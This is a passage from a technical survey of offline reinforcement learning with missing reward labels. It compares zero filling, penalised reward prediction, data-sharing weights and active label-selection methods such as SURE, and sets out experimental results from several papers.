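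They blame CQL for pulling the policy towards the recorded behaviour, most of which was now poor jumping. The divergence between the policy learned from the jumping data and the behaviour in the training set rose from 3 to 27.5 when they added the running data. A larger divergence isn't always harmful, though. When the data for all three tasks was mediocre, sharing all of it also increased the divergence but raised the average return from 285 to 748.

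CDS chooses its training data as part of the optimisation. A pessimistic algorithm looks for the policy with the highest estimated return minus α times the distance from the recorded behaviour. Adding or removing transitions changes the recorded behaviour, so CDS can also choose the data to maximise this quantity. Solving this exactly is impractical, so CDS approximates the solution by keeping transitions with high conservative Q-values (the values after the penalty) and repeats the selection as those values change during training.

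A simpler rule, which admits a transition only if it reduces the distance between the policy and the data, turned out to be too strict. On the four Meta-World tasks it averaged 49.3%, compared with 59.4% for sharing everything and 70.1% for CDS. On the image tasks, CDS averaged 74.8% and sharing everything averaged 66.4%. CDS also brought the jumping walker back up to 1,418, slightly below the 1,575 from the jumping data alone.

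All these runs used true rewards. In 2022, Yu and colleagues argued that the same selection would also reduce the bias from zero filling. They first derived the mix of data that minimises the bias term. Each state-action pair should have a share proportional to

√(share of the labelled data × share under the learned policy)

A state-action pair that makes up 4% of the labelled data and 9% of the policy's time gets a share of √(0.04 × 0.09) = 0.06, before the shares are rescaled to add up to 1. A pair missing from the labelled data gets 0, which would discard the steps that extend coverage. A second theorem therefore balances the bias against the sampling error. Its solution depends on how often the policy visits each state, which is difficult to estimate offline, so the paper uses the CDS weights instead.

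The weights helped in most of the experiments. They raised average success from 56.4% to 71.2% on Meta-World, from 67.3% to 75.0% on the image tasks, and from 33.1% to 47.1% in the large AntMaze. On Meta-World and the image tasks, zero rewards with the weights did as well as CDS with true rewards, so choosing the right data mattered more there than labelling it correctly. But on hopper with random labelled data and medium unlabelled data, zero rewards with the weights scored 63.5, while CDS with true rewards scored 92.3.

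None of the reported runs applied the weights to predicted rewards. The gap on Meta-World between 71.2% for weighted zeros and 41.0% for unweighted predictions therefore reflects a difference in both rewards and weighting, and the weighting may account for much of it.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda et al., 2025) tested zero filling in a driving simulator. A car had to stop for pedestrians who stepped onto a crossing from behind a parked vehicle. In the zero-filled version of the 100-episode dataset, 50 episodes chosen at random had rewards from the simulator, and the other 50 had zeros. In the comparison version, every step had a reward from a formula that took into account the car's speed and the pedestrians visible in the camera image.

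The table gives the percentage of successful runs, averaged over three levels of pedestrian traffic with 100 runs each. BPPO starts from a cloned policy and improves it in small steps.

| Algorithm | Partly hidden crossing, formula | Partly hidden crossing, zeros | Fully hidden crossing, formula | Fully hidden crossing, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 99 | 97 | 93 | 89 |
| CQL | 92 | 92 | 56 | 48 |
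| BPPO | 95 | 95 | 94 | 92 |

Filling the missing rewards with zero barely lowered performance when the view was partly blocked, and lowered it by a few points when the view was fully blocked. With IQL and CQL, more cars ran out of time, but collisions did not become more common.

This is a lenient test because the unlabelled episodes were a random half of the data, so f was about 0.5 for every kind of step. The average label is then half the true reward plus half the filled-in constant, which preserves the ranking of rewards whatever the constant is. Driving fast towards a pedestrian earned a negative reward, so a zero could make a dangerous step look acceptable. If the unlabelled half had contained most of the near misses, the zeros could have done far more harm.

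*Which Rewards Matter?* shows that a policy's return can depend heavily on which states are labelled. Its experiments use zero filling with Q-learning in small simulated worlds and label either all the transitions from a state or none of them, so f is always 1 or 0. In a world of two connected rooms, labelling half of the states at random gave an average return of 0.7 out of a possible 1. Labelling the same number but favouring the states that the recorded policy visited most gave 0.2.

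Some of the same researchers have since filled in missing rewards with penalised predictions instead of zeros. In that November 2026 work on limited feedback, Zhang and colleagues call zero filling surprisingly effective despite its bias.

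## Lowering predicted rewards where the model is uncertain

Penalised prediction keeps a predicted reward where the labelled data support it and lowers it elsewhere. Hu and colleagues call their version provable data sharing (PDS). They derived it for a simplified linear problem, where they could prove a performance bound, and then built a practical version with neural networks.

### The linear case

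Suppose each state-action pair has d known numerical features, φ, and its true reward is their weighted sum, φ·θ. The weights θ are unknown but the same for every pair.

Ridge regression estimates the weights from the labelled data by minimising

sum over labelled transitions of (φ·θ − r)² + ν‖θ‖²

The first part measures how badly the weights fit the known rewards. The second discourages large weights, which matters most when there are few labels. Call the resulting estimate θ̂. Its likely error depends on the matrix

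Λ = νI + sum over labelled transitions of φφᵀ

which adds up how much labelled data there is in each direction of the feature space. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in the region

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Λ (θ − θ̂) ≤ α²

This is an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in directions with many labels and wide in directions with few. The size α grows with the number of features and the confidence required. For any weights inside the ellipsoid, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the difference between φ·θ and φ·θ̂ to α√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Subtracting that limit gives the penalised reward, which Hu and colleagues clip at zero:

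max(φ·θ̂ − α√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), 0)

In the simplest case, every state-action pair has its own feature, and the square root becomes 1/√(ν + n), where n is the number of labels for that pair. With ν = 1 and α = 1, an action with 99 labels that average 0.6 has a prediction of 0.594 and a penalty of 0.1, so its penalised reward is 0.494. An action with three labels, all equal to 1, has a prediction of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.5, so its penalised reward is 0.25. The penalty therefore moves the first action ahead of the second.

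Unlabelled recordings of the second action would not change its penalty, however many there were. A labelled transition constrains θ through the equation φ·θ ≈ r, but without r, the features φ don't rule out any value of θ. Adding unlabelled features to Λ would shrink the ellipsoid without adding information about the reward, so the true weights could easily lie outside it.

The α in the proof is much larger than 1. It is about 25 with ten features, 10,000 labels, δ = 0.05 and rewards of at most 1. If ten state-action pairs had 1,000 labels each, the penalty would be 0.78, so a reward of 1 would fall to about 0.22. With far fewer labels, the penalty would reduce every reward to 0, which is the same as zero filling.

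### What remains with unlimited unlabelled data

The performance bound applies to a more elaborate version of the method, which searches the ellipsoid for the single set of weights that gives the lowest estimated return, then runs pessimistic value iteration with the resulting rewards. The formula above avoids this search by taking the worst case separately for each state-action pair.

With rewards of at most 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the suboptimality is at most

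d^1.5/(1 − γ)² × 1/√(N₀C₀ + N₁C₁) + d/(1 − γ) × 1/√(N₀C₀)

where N₀ and N₁ are the sizes of the labelled and unlabelled sets, and C₀ and C₁ are their coverage coefficients. The first term comes from the offline algorithm's limited data and the second from uncertainty about the reward.

Suppose there are 10,000 labelled transitions with a coefficient of 0.5 and a million unlabelled ones with a coefficient of 0.1. Adding the unlabelled data multiplies the first term by √(5,000/105,000), or about 0.22, and doesn't change the second term. With unlimited unlabelled data, the first term vanishes and the problem is as hard as a linear bandit, where only the rewards are uncertain. Halving the remaining term requires four times as many labels with the same coverage.

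The ratio of the remaining term to the bound without unlabelled data is proportional to (1 − γ)/√d. Unlabelled data should therefore help most in long tasks, where γ is close to 1, with many features, where d is large. Hu and colleagues construct an unfavourable dataset for which the bound is tight, but typical data could give a much better policy than the bound guarantees.

### Ten networks instead of a formula

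A neural network learns its own features, so the formula for the ellipsoid no longer applies. Hu and colleagues instead train ten reward models on the same labelled data and measure how much they disagree. If μ is the mean of the ten predictions for a transition and σ is their standard deviation, the penalised reward is

max(μ − kσ, 0)

With k = 0, the method is plain prediction with an averaged model. With μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.05, the reward falls to 0.55 at k = 5 and reaches 0 at k = 16. At the other extreme, a large enough k is the same as zero filling, because it turns every reward into 0 unless the ten models agree exactly. When Hu and colleagues varied k on hopper and walker2d, values between the extremes gave the best trade-off.

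Their main experiments used the automatic rule described earlier, which starts from the lowest of the ten predictions and sets k to 25 times the relative shortfall in the unlabelled set's average predicted reward. The lowest of ten predictions is typically about 1.5 standard deviations below their mean, so the total penalty is about 6.5 standard deviations at k = 5. At k = 0 the penalty is still about 1.5 standard deviations, so this version never becomes plain prediction.

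### Results with IQL

Hu and colleagues trained every policy with IQL and averaged five runs. The table shows normalised scores for six of their ten hopper and walker2d tests, each with 50,000 labelled transitions.

| Task | Labelled | Unlabelled | Zeros | Predictions | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | Medium, 100,000 | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
| Hopper | Expert | Random, 100,000 | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
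| Hopper | Random | Expert, 100,000 | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d | Medium | Medium, 600,000 | 74.8 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Walker2d | Expert | Random, 100,000 | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker2d | Random | Expert, 100,000 | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

PDS had the highest score of the three filling methods in eight of the ten tests. Filling with zeros scored higher on hopper with expert labels and random unlabelled data, and filling with predictions scored slightly higher on walker2d with the largest unlabelled set.

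The size of the advantage is uncertain because a second set of runs, on data described the same way, gave quite different scores. With expert labels and random unlabelled data, PDS scored 42.7 on hopper and 39.5 on walker2d in the first set, but 61.5 and 77.6 in the second. The higher hopper score would have beaten zero filling.

Tuning the reward model also made a large difference. On walker2d with expert labels, training it for two passes through the data instead of one raised the plain-prediction score from 2.9 to 39.6. On hopper with random labels, a larger network raised the plain-prediction score to 92.3, compared with 93.8 for PDS in the same set of runs, so the penalty added little there once the reward model was large enough.

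On Meta-World, Hu and colleagues report average returns:

| Task | Labelled data only | Zeros | Predictions | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 4.8 | 16.2 | 26.4 | 25.5 | 20.6 |
| Close door | 0.0 | 0.0 | 110.8 | 114.3 | 113.2 |
| Open drawer | 29.6 | 30.4 | 102.6 | 153.8 | 135.6 |
| Close drawer | 175.0 | 182.2 | 182.2 | 182.8 | 182.6 |
| Average | 52.4 | 57.2 | 105.5 | 119.1 | 113.0 |

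Almost all of PDS's lead over plain prediction comes from the drawer-opening task. On the other three tasks, the two methods differ by less than 4 points.

PDS did not always score highest on AntMaze either. Hu and colleagues divided the recorded walks among several goals, at random or according to where each walk ended. In one of the four tests, PDS scored 53.2, while zero rewards with conservative data sharing (CDS) weights scored 33.3. In another, PDS scored 29.2 and the weighted zero rewards scored 37.2. In the remaining two, PDS was within a point of the best competing method.

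### Two opposite results for zero filling

Zero filling scored 4.3 on hopper with random labels and expert unlabelled data, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported 95.9 for a mixture described the same way. The table compares the set-ups.

| Study | Learner | Labelled random | Unlabelled expert | Zeros | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | CQL | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 95.9 | 102.8 |
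| Yu and colleagues | CQL | 10,000 | 100,000 | 81.8 | 96.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | IQL | 50,000 | 100,000 | 4.3 | 40.1 |

The number of unlabelled transitions can't be the main cause of the gap, because the scores are still 81.8 and 4.3 when both studies use 100,000. Much of the gap comes from the learner or some other part of the set-up rather than from wrong labels, since the scores are 96.3 and 40.1 even when every reward is correct.

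The effects of the remaining differences are hard to separate because they changed together. Hu and colleagues used a different learner and five times as many labelled transitions. Yu and colleagues drew half of each batch from the labelled set, whereas Hu and colleagues describe joining the two sets, which would make about a third of each batch random data. Hu and colleagues' label count is also unclear, because they report 50 labelled trajectories in one place and 50,000 transitions in another. These figures agree only if every trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, but a hopper that moves at random usually falls within a few dozen steps.

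The choice of learner is a plausible explanation. A hopper earns reward for every step it stays upright, so even random steps have positive labels, while zero filling gives the expert's steps a reward of 0. Near the start of a run, where both kinds of behaviour occur, the random actions therefore have higher labels than the expert's. IQL gives more weight to recorded actions with high estimated values, so it may have copied the random ones. CQL's penalty weight of 5 pulled the policy strongly towards the recorded behaviour in this test, and may have kept it close to the expert despite the labels. Nobody has confirmed this, and neither study ran both learners on the same mixture.

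*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides some further evidence. It uses fitted Q iteration, which repeats the Bellman backup by regression and has no pessimism of its own. In its simulated problem, zero filling did worse as the unlabelled set grew, whereas with CQL on hopper it improved. The problems differ as well as the learners, so this supports the explanation only weakly.

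The number of labels may help to explain why predicted rewards did well for Hu and colleagues. When Yu and colleagues combined 10,000 random labels with medium unlabelled data, predicted rewards scored 33.4 and zero rewards scored 51.9. With 20,000 labels, the scores were 47.5 and 59.9, so the gap narrowed from 18.5 points to 12.4.

Meta-World allows a cleaner comparison because both studies used the same four tasks and the same amounts of labelled data. In both, predicted rewards worked better than zero rewards for closing the door. For opening the door and the drawer, zero rewards worked better with CQL, but predicted rewards worked better with IQL. This difference could come from the learning algorithm or from the reward model, which was a classifier in the first study and a regression in the second.

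### Scores above the true-reward reference

PDS scored 92.3 on hopper with random labels, more than twice the 40.1 of the reference trained on true rewards. The penalty can't be the main reason, because predicted rewards without the penalty scored 84.7. Using true rewards removes label errors, but the learner still has to estimate values from limited data and choose between good and bad recorded behaviour, and wrong labels can make that choice easier.

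A reward model that has seen only random hopping might, for example, overrate the expert's fast, upright movement. The expert data would then look even better than it is, and IQL would copy more of it. Hu and colleagues report no measurements that would confirm this.

The penalty probably matters more when the labels come from an expert and the unlabelled data are random. On walker2d, predictions scored 2.7, the reference 22.6 and PDS 39.5. Suppose an expert step has a true reward of 3 and a random step a true reward of 1. If the models disagree about the random step and the penalty lowers its label to 0, the gap widens from 2 to 3 and the policy favours the expert's actions more strongly. The penalty then works much like the CDS weights, which also reduce the influence of poor data.

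On Meta-World, the difference between the averages of 119.1 and 113.0 could easily be chance, because their reported spreads are 18.1 and 19.6.

### When all ten models agree on a wrong reward

The standard deviation of an ensemble measures how much its models' predictions differ. It can be low even when the predictions are wrong, because models trained on the same labels can learn the same mistake.

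Suppose a robot has to lift a cup, and the gripper holds a cup whenever it is raised in the labelled recordings. All ten models may learn that a raised gripper means success. For an empty raised gripper, their predictions might average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a penalty of 6.5 standard deviations lowers the reward only to 0.77. A success in unusual lighting might also average 0.9 but with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the same penalty lowers its reward to 0.25, well below the reward for the failure.

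Increasing k makes this worse, because the real success's reward reaches 0 long before the failure's does. Adding more models only estimates the same misleading standard deviation more precisely. An ensemble also can't detect a consistent mistake by the annotators, since every model learns it.

The linear formula has an advantage here because its penalty depends on how much labelled data resembles a transition, so it can penalise a transition even when every model would make the same prediction. However, it needs a feature that distinguishes a full gripper from an empty one. Without one, the formula treats the two as identical and gives the empty gripper a small penalty.

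### Penalties based on similarity

Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the linear method to curved reward functions. They use a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two state-action pairs. In their experiments, similarity is 1 for identical pairs and falls towards 0 with distance. A prediction then draws on the known rewards of similar pairs, and the penalty is proportional to

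√(k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + νI)⁻¹ k(z))

where z is the pair in question, k(z, z) is its similarity to itself, k(z) lists its similarities to the labelled pairs, and K holds the labelled pairs' similarities to one another. Suppose that ν = 1 and the labelled data contain one action 99 times. The square root is 0.1 for that action, as in the linear example. It is 0.45 for an action with a similarity of 0.9, and 1 for an action with a similarity of 0.

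The bound again has one term for the rewards, which only labels can reduce, and one for the offline algorithm. Lai and colleagues analyse tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and use a separate part of the data for each step. Compared with PDS in the linear case with d features, this improves the second term by a factor of √d but worsens it by a factor of √H. With 25 features and 100 steps, these factors are 5 and 10, so the second term is worse by a factor of 2 overall.

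The explicit convergence rates also require data that cover every direction of the feature space. Lai and colleagues show that such coverage is impossible when a kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, as theirs does. Results on a toy problem still followed the predicted pattern. On CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the kernel generally did better than linear, quadratic and cubic features in tests with up to 500 unlabelled episodes. They did not compare the kernel with an ensemble of neural networks.

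### Using unlabelled data to reduce reward uncertainty

Zhu and colleagues do use unlabelled data to reduce uncertainty about the reward, which seems to contradict the result of Hu and colleagues. Their method combines a simple model, linear in fixed features, with a more flexible one:

1. Train a random forest on the labelled data to predict rewards.
2. Fit the simple model to the forest's errors on the labelled data.
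3. Fit the simple model to the forest's predictions on the unlabelled data.
4. Add the two sets of weights, and subtract a multiple of their combined standard error from each predicted reward.

The simplest case, estimating a single average reward, shows where the gain comes from. With 100 labelled rewards that have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05. If the forest's errors have a standard deviation of only 0.2, their average over those labels has a standard error of 0.02. Averaging the forest's predictions over 10,000 unlabelled transitions adds very little uncertainty, so the combined standard error is about 0.021, and the penalty can be less than half as large as with the labels alone.

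The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hu and colleagues assume that the linear model is exactly right, so its errors contain no pattern for a forest to learn. Zhu and colleagues gain precision when the simple model is only approximate and the forest predicts much of its error.

The correction works best if the labelled and unlabelled data have similar distributions. Otherwise, the simple model's fit to the forest's predictions can differ between the two sets, and the correction can introduce bias. The procedure may also underestimate the forest's errors because it measures them on the forest's training data, which cross-fitting would avoid.

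After relabelling, Zhu and colleagues run an ordinary learner without pessimism about Q-values, so they call the method semi-pessimistic. The method needs labelled data that cover what the best policy does, and labelled and unlabelled data that together cover what any policy might do. The second condition is realistic if the unlabelled data are close to random exploration. When the unlabelled behaviour was closer to optimal, and therefore less varied, a version with an extra penalty for uncertain dynamics did better.

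Zhu and colleagues designed the method for deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease in which implanted electrodes send pulses to the brain. One patient's data included brain signals recorded by the device every second, but a score for slowness of movement only every two minutes. They fitted a simulator to these data and generated 160 labelled and 19,200 unlabelled observations, choosing randomly between two strengths of stimulation. The table shows average total rewards over 200 repetitions. All are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

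| Method | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Zeros | −1,205 |
| Labelled data only | −1,198 |
| Labelled data only, penalised rewards | −1,179 |
| Predictions | −1,166 |
| PDS | −1,142 |
| Semi-pessimistic | −1,124 |

The standard errors are at most about 2, so these differences are not due to chance. But the simulator's true reward was itself a random forest, which favours a method that uses a random forest to predict it. The semi-pessimistic method also had the highest return in most of the tests on halfcheetah, walker2d and hopper, but Zhu and colleagues left PDS out of that comparison.

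## Choosing which transitions to label next

Hu and colleagues proved a bound in which one term shrinks only with more true reward labels. If a team has four million recorded transitions and can pay to label a few thousand, which ones it should choose depends on how it will use the labels.

### When labels go straight to the policy learner

*Which Rewards Matter?* studies a limited-feedback setting without a reward model. The team picks as many states as its label budget allows and receives the true reward for every recorded transition that starts in one of them. All other transitions get a reward of zero. A label on one square of a maze therefore provides no information about the reward of the next square.

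The paper compares several rules for picking states, and none is best in every case. With few labels, choosing the states that occur most often in the data generally helps. With more labels, the Q-values become more reliable, and a "guided" rule generally does well. It combines visit counts with a preference for states that lead in one step to the state with the highest current value.

On a grid with a cliff, labelling the states that the newest policy visits worked best at most budgets. With 30% of the states labelled, this rule gave an average return of −93, compared with −463 for labelling the states most common in the data and −1,275 for labelling states uniformly at random. If missing rewards are set to zero, the data shows no penalty for stepping off the cliff until someone labels that step. A policy trained on that data may head for the cliff, and this rule then labels the states it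 visits there.

Uniform choice did best in the world of two connected rooms. The paper attributes this to the doorway, a rarely visited state that every route has to cross. But the doorway's true reward is 0, so labeling it changes nothing when missing rewards are filled with zero. The only reward comes from stepping onto the goal, so the useful labels are on the squares next to it. If there are two such squares, a random 30% of the states includes at least one of them about 51% of the time, and a random 70% does 91% of the time. The average returns at these two fractions were 0.53 and 0.91, so the policies probably succeeded whenever the labels included the reward.

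The paper also reports a search for the best set of states, which scored each candidate set by training a policy on it and measuring the policy's true return. Testing all 126 trillion ways to pick 25 states out of 50 would take more than 100,000 years at 2,000 sets a minute. Adding one state at a time, always the one that raises the return most, takes 950 tests and came close to the best sets. But each test requires running a policy in the real task, which a team with only a fixed dataset can't do.

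The best sets still show which labels are worth having. In worlds where every move works as intended, the goal came first, followed by states along the best route. Where moves sometimes go wrong, the best sets also included nearby states from which the policy could return to that route. Traps also appeared early, because the policy has to learn to avoid them.

### Keeping the labels to train a reward model

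In their later work on limited feedback, Zhang and colleagues keep each label and use it to train a reward model with penalised predictions. One label can then change the predicted reward of every similar transition. Their method for choosing labels, Successor-Guided Uncertainty Reduction (SURE), starts from a bound on the learned policy's suboptimality:

suboptimality ≤ Γ + 2α/(1 − γ) × √(average of σ² over the best policy's visits)

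σ is the reward uncertainty of a state-action pair, α is the multiplier in the penalty, and Γ depends only on the recorded transitions. New labels can't change Γ, so they can help only by reducing σ for state-action pairs that the best policy visits.

The proof follows the best policy and the learned policy under both sets of rewards:

- The penalised rewards understate the best policy's return. A prediction can be too low by ασ, and the penalty subtracts another ασ, so the error is at most 2ασ per step. Adding this up over a discounted run gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).
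- The offline learner may miss the best policy for the penalised rewards, but by no more than Γ.
- The learned policy's true return is at least as high as its penalised return, so this comparison adds nothing to the loss.

Suppose the best policy spends 90% of its time on action X and 10% on action Y, the two actions share no features, and each has three labels. With the linear formula and ν = 1, σ² is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 for both. A fourth label for X lowers the policy's average σ² from 0.25 to 0.205, while a fourth label for Y lowers it only to 0.245. If X already had 99 labels, another would lower the average by less than 0.0001, so labeling Y would be better.

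Nobody knows where the best policy goes before learning it, so SURE has to estimate this from the current policy.

### Successor features

SURE makes this estimate using successor features. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) developed these from the older successor representation. The successor features of a state-action pair predict how much of each feature a policy will encounter from there on, with later steps discounted.

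Suppose one feature is 1 when a robot stands in a doorway and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.9. If the policy takes the robot through the doorway once, two steps from now, the successor feature is 0.81. If that happens ten steps from now instead, the value is 0.35, and if it never happens, 0.

When rewards are a weighted sum of features, multiplying a policy's successor features by the same weights gives its Q-values. Barreto and colleagues used this to transfer learning between tasks. If only the rewards change, the same successor features with new weights give the policy's new Q-values.

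The main advantage for SURE is that successor features contain no rewards, so unlabelled transitions can help estimate them. Zhang and colleagues use ridge regression to find a matrix M that predicts the next step's features from the current features φ under the current policy. The successor features are then (I − γM)⁻¹φ.

### The score and the loop

SURE uses the transitions with the highest current Q-values as targets, 5 to 64 of them depending on the task. For each unlabelled candidate, it multiplies its successor features by the features of each target and averages the results. A high average means the policy tends to reach states like the targets from that candidate. SURE sets negative averages to 0 and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

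The reachability ρ is 90% of this value plus 10% of the candidate's share of the unlabelled data. The 10% stops wrong early Q-values from ruling out whole regions. The final score is

score = ρ × σ²/(1 + σ²)

These invented candidates show how the two factors combine:

| Candidate | ρ | σ² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step on a well-labelled route to the goal | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0019 |
| Step in an unlabelled dead end | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0005 |
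| Step on a possible shortcut with few labels | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0067 |

Reachability alone would pick the known route, and uncertainty alone would pick the dead end. SURE picks the shortcut.

The score approximates a more exact rule, based on how much one label would reduce uncertainty across all the transitions that ρ favours. A label in a side corridor can improve predictions on the main route if the two look alike, but SURE's score accounts only for the side corridor's own reachability. Zhang and colleagues prove that the reward term in the bound falls roughly with the square root of the number of labels, but only for the exact rule with a fixed ρ. The proof doesn't cover SURE's simpler score or a ρ that changes with the policy.

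The full procedure in the larger experiments was:

1. Label 64 transitions chosen at random.
2. Fit the penalised reward model and relabel the unlabelled transitions.
3. Train a policy and its Q-values offline.
4. Recompute the successor features, the targets and the scores.
5. Label the 64 candidates with the highest scores, and go back to step 2.

When the budget runs out, the reward model and the policy are trained one last time. The loop resembles the repeated sketching that Cabi's team used to repair delusions, but it doesn't require running the intermediate policies. One weakness is that the scores don't change within a batch, so the 64 candidates may be near-copies of one another.

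### How many labels SURE needed

Zhang and colleagues tested SURE on four simulated tasks with continuous states, averaging results over 50 trials for each method. The datasets had 15,000 transitions for a two-room world, about two million for the medium Maze2D maze, about four million for the large one, and about 200,000 for the "medium-replay" halfcheetah data. Every method penalised rewards in the same way and then trained a policy with IQL, so only the choice of labels differed.

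*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (IDRL; Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents a rival method, in which the agent asks only about rewards that could change which policy looks best. In the paper's example, a robot has four moves to collect food and can first ask a person to rate each item. Both routes that might be best include the cherry, and neither includes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

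The table shows the percentage of distinct states that needed labels for the policy to reach 95% of the return of the true-reward reference.

| How labels were chosen | Medium maze | Large maze | Halfcheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| IDRL | 0.32 | 0.64 | 6.18 |
| Reachability only | 1.46 | 2.51 | 4.10 |
| Uncertainty only | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.49 |
| Guided rule | 1.74 | 3.28 | 6.64 |
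| Uniform | 2.25 | 2.88 | 7.06 |

In the large maze, SURE needed about 6,000 labels and uniform choice needed about 115,000. In halfcheetah, SURE needed about 1,400 and uniform choice about 14,000. In the two-room world, SURE needed labels for 3.17% of the transitions, or roughly 475, the lowest share of any method.

In halfcheetah, SURE's advantage over uniform choice appears only near the top of the return scale. To reach 80% of the reference return, SURE needed labels for 0.30% of the states and uniform choice needed them for 0.36%. In the large maze, the figures were 0.06% and 2.38%. The halfcheetah comparison also has no run with the same reward everywhere, so we can't tell how much of the 80% came from the labels. Using the same reward everywhere did nearly as well as using true rewards on some of the datasets that Shin and colleagues tested.

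A smaller test used artificial environments in which rewards and dynamics were linear in eight known features. With 48 states, SURE reached 95% of the reference return with 12 labels out of a possible 4,096, while choosing transitions uniformly at random required 132. The exact rule also required 12, so using the simpler score did not increase the number of labels needed.

These counts are probably coarse. Every count reported for this test is 4 plus a power of two (8, 12, 20, 36, 68 or 132), which suggests that the team checked performance only at those budgets. If so, uniform choice may have needed anywhere from 69 to 132 labels, and a small difference between SURE and the exact rule would not have shown up.

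SURE also used fewer labels than uniform choice with other offline algorithms. To reach 90% of TD3+BC's own reference return, SURE used labels for 0.14% of the states in the medium maze and 0.52% in halfcheetah, while uniform choice used 1.92% and 2.36%. With CQL, SURE used 0.16% and 0.55%, and uniform choice used 2.00% and 2.44%.

### When one factor is not enough

Choosing transitions by uncertainty alone fails when the unfamiliar parts of the data are irrelevant to the task. In the large maze, this method needed almost as many labels as choosing uniformly at random. Choosing by reachability alone fails when the current value estimates are wrong, because it keeps selecting transitions from states that those estimates already rate highly.

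In a maze experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the policy improved when they added 50 labels from each cell. When the existing labels were spread across the maze, uncertainty was similar everywhere, and the most useful new labels were along the route to the goal. Selecting by reachability picked many of these cells, while selecting by uncertainty picked few. When the existing labels were clustered in one area, the most useful new labels were outside it, but selecting by reachability favored cells in the cluster.

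IDRL was the closest competitor in the mazes but did poorly in halfcheetah, where Zhang and colleagues think it is harder to estimate the returns of candidate policies from few rewards. Lindner and colleagues designed IDRL for a learner that can easily act in the world, so the offline version had to estimate those returns from the dataset. IDRL still accounts for whether a label could change the choice of policy, which SURE doesn't. SURE would give the cherry a high score because its rating is uncertain and it lies on every good route, even though that rating can't affect the choice of route.

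The same idea applies to comparisons between clips. *OPRIDE* (2026) chooses which clips from a fixed dataset to compare so that less effort goes into learning accurate rewards in low-return regions. It needed far fewer labeled comparisons than earlier methods, including those that select comparisons on which reward models disagree.

### The cost of a label

In the large maze, SURE used about 20 times as much computation as uniform choice but needed only about one-thirtieth as many labels to reach 90% of the reference return. The extra computation is worthwhile in drug discovery, an example from *Which Rewards Matter?*, where testing one compound can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, but it is less attractive when a person can provide a label in a second.

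Most of the computation goes into retraining the policy. Collecting 6,000 labels in batches of 64 takes more than 90 rounds, and annotators would have to wait for a new policy before each batch. Larger batches would mean fewer rounds, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how larger batches affect the results. They did vary the size of the first batch, which is random. Raising it from 64 labels to 400 increased the number of labels needed to reach 80% of the reference return by about 12% in the large maze and 20% in halfcheetah.

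*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) speeds up a different part of the process. Choosing comparisons by disagreement usually means retraining several reward models on all the answers so far. Zhou and Biyik instead update a single model and its uncertainty after each answer, using a small number of combinations of the network's weights. Their method ran much faster than the alternatives they tested, and the resulting policies were competitive. It doesn't need a new policy between questions, but it also has no way to check whether an answer is about behavior that a good policy would produce.

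In the SURE experiments, Zhang and colleagues hid the rewards in each dataset and revealed the exact value for each transition a method selected, so no human annotators were involved. A person would have to judge thousands of isolated transitions scattered across the dataset. Cabi's annotators worked much faster by sketching rewards over whole videos, so using 30 times fewer labels would not necessarily reduce the work by the same factor.

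SURE would also have trouble detecting annotators' mistakes. In the linear formula, σ depends on which transitions are labeled, not on the label values. If an annotator gives contradictory rewards to similar transitions, σ falls just as much as if the rewards agreed, and SURE then selects transitions from other parts of the data.

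## Why some policies succeed with wrong rewards

A reward model can be badly wrong and still produce a good policy. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline policies on rewards that carried no information about the task or were the negative of the true ones. On the medium hopper data, one algorithm scored 84.8 with the true rewards, 94.0 with zero rewards and 91.5 with negated rewards. Behaviour cloning scored 53.3, so the policies were doing more than copying the behaviour in the data.

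Shin and colleagues had already noticed that a constant reward is enough to train a successful policy on some of these datasets. Li and colleagues tested the effect on a much larger scale and worked out why it happens.

### The experiment

The team used five algorithms: IQL, CQL, ATAC, PSPI and the decision transformer. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and train the policy against a critic trained to find the lowest values still roughly consistent with the data. The decision transformer learns to predict the recorded action from recent states and a target return, and does not maximise rewards.

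The data were 15 D4RL datasets (five each for hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah) and 15 Meta-World tasks. Each algorithm trained on the true rewards and on three wrong versions:

- zero for every transition;
- a random number between 0 and 1 for every transition;
- the true reward with its sign reversed.

With the runs for choosing settings, this came to about 16,000 trained policies. Each reported score averages ten training runs. These are ATAC's scores on seven of the D4RL datasets:

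| Dataset | Cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
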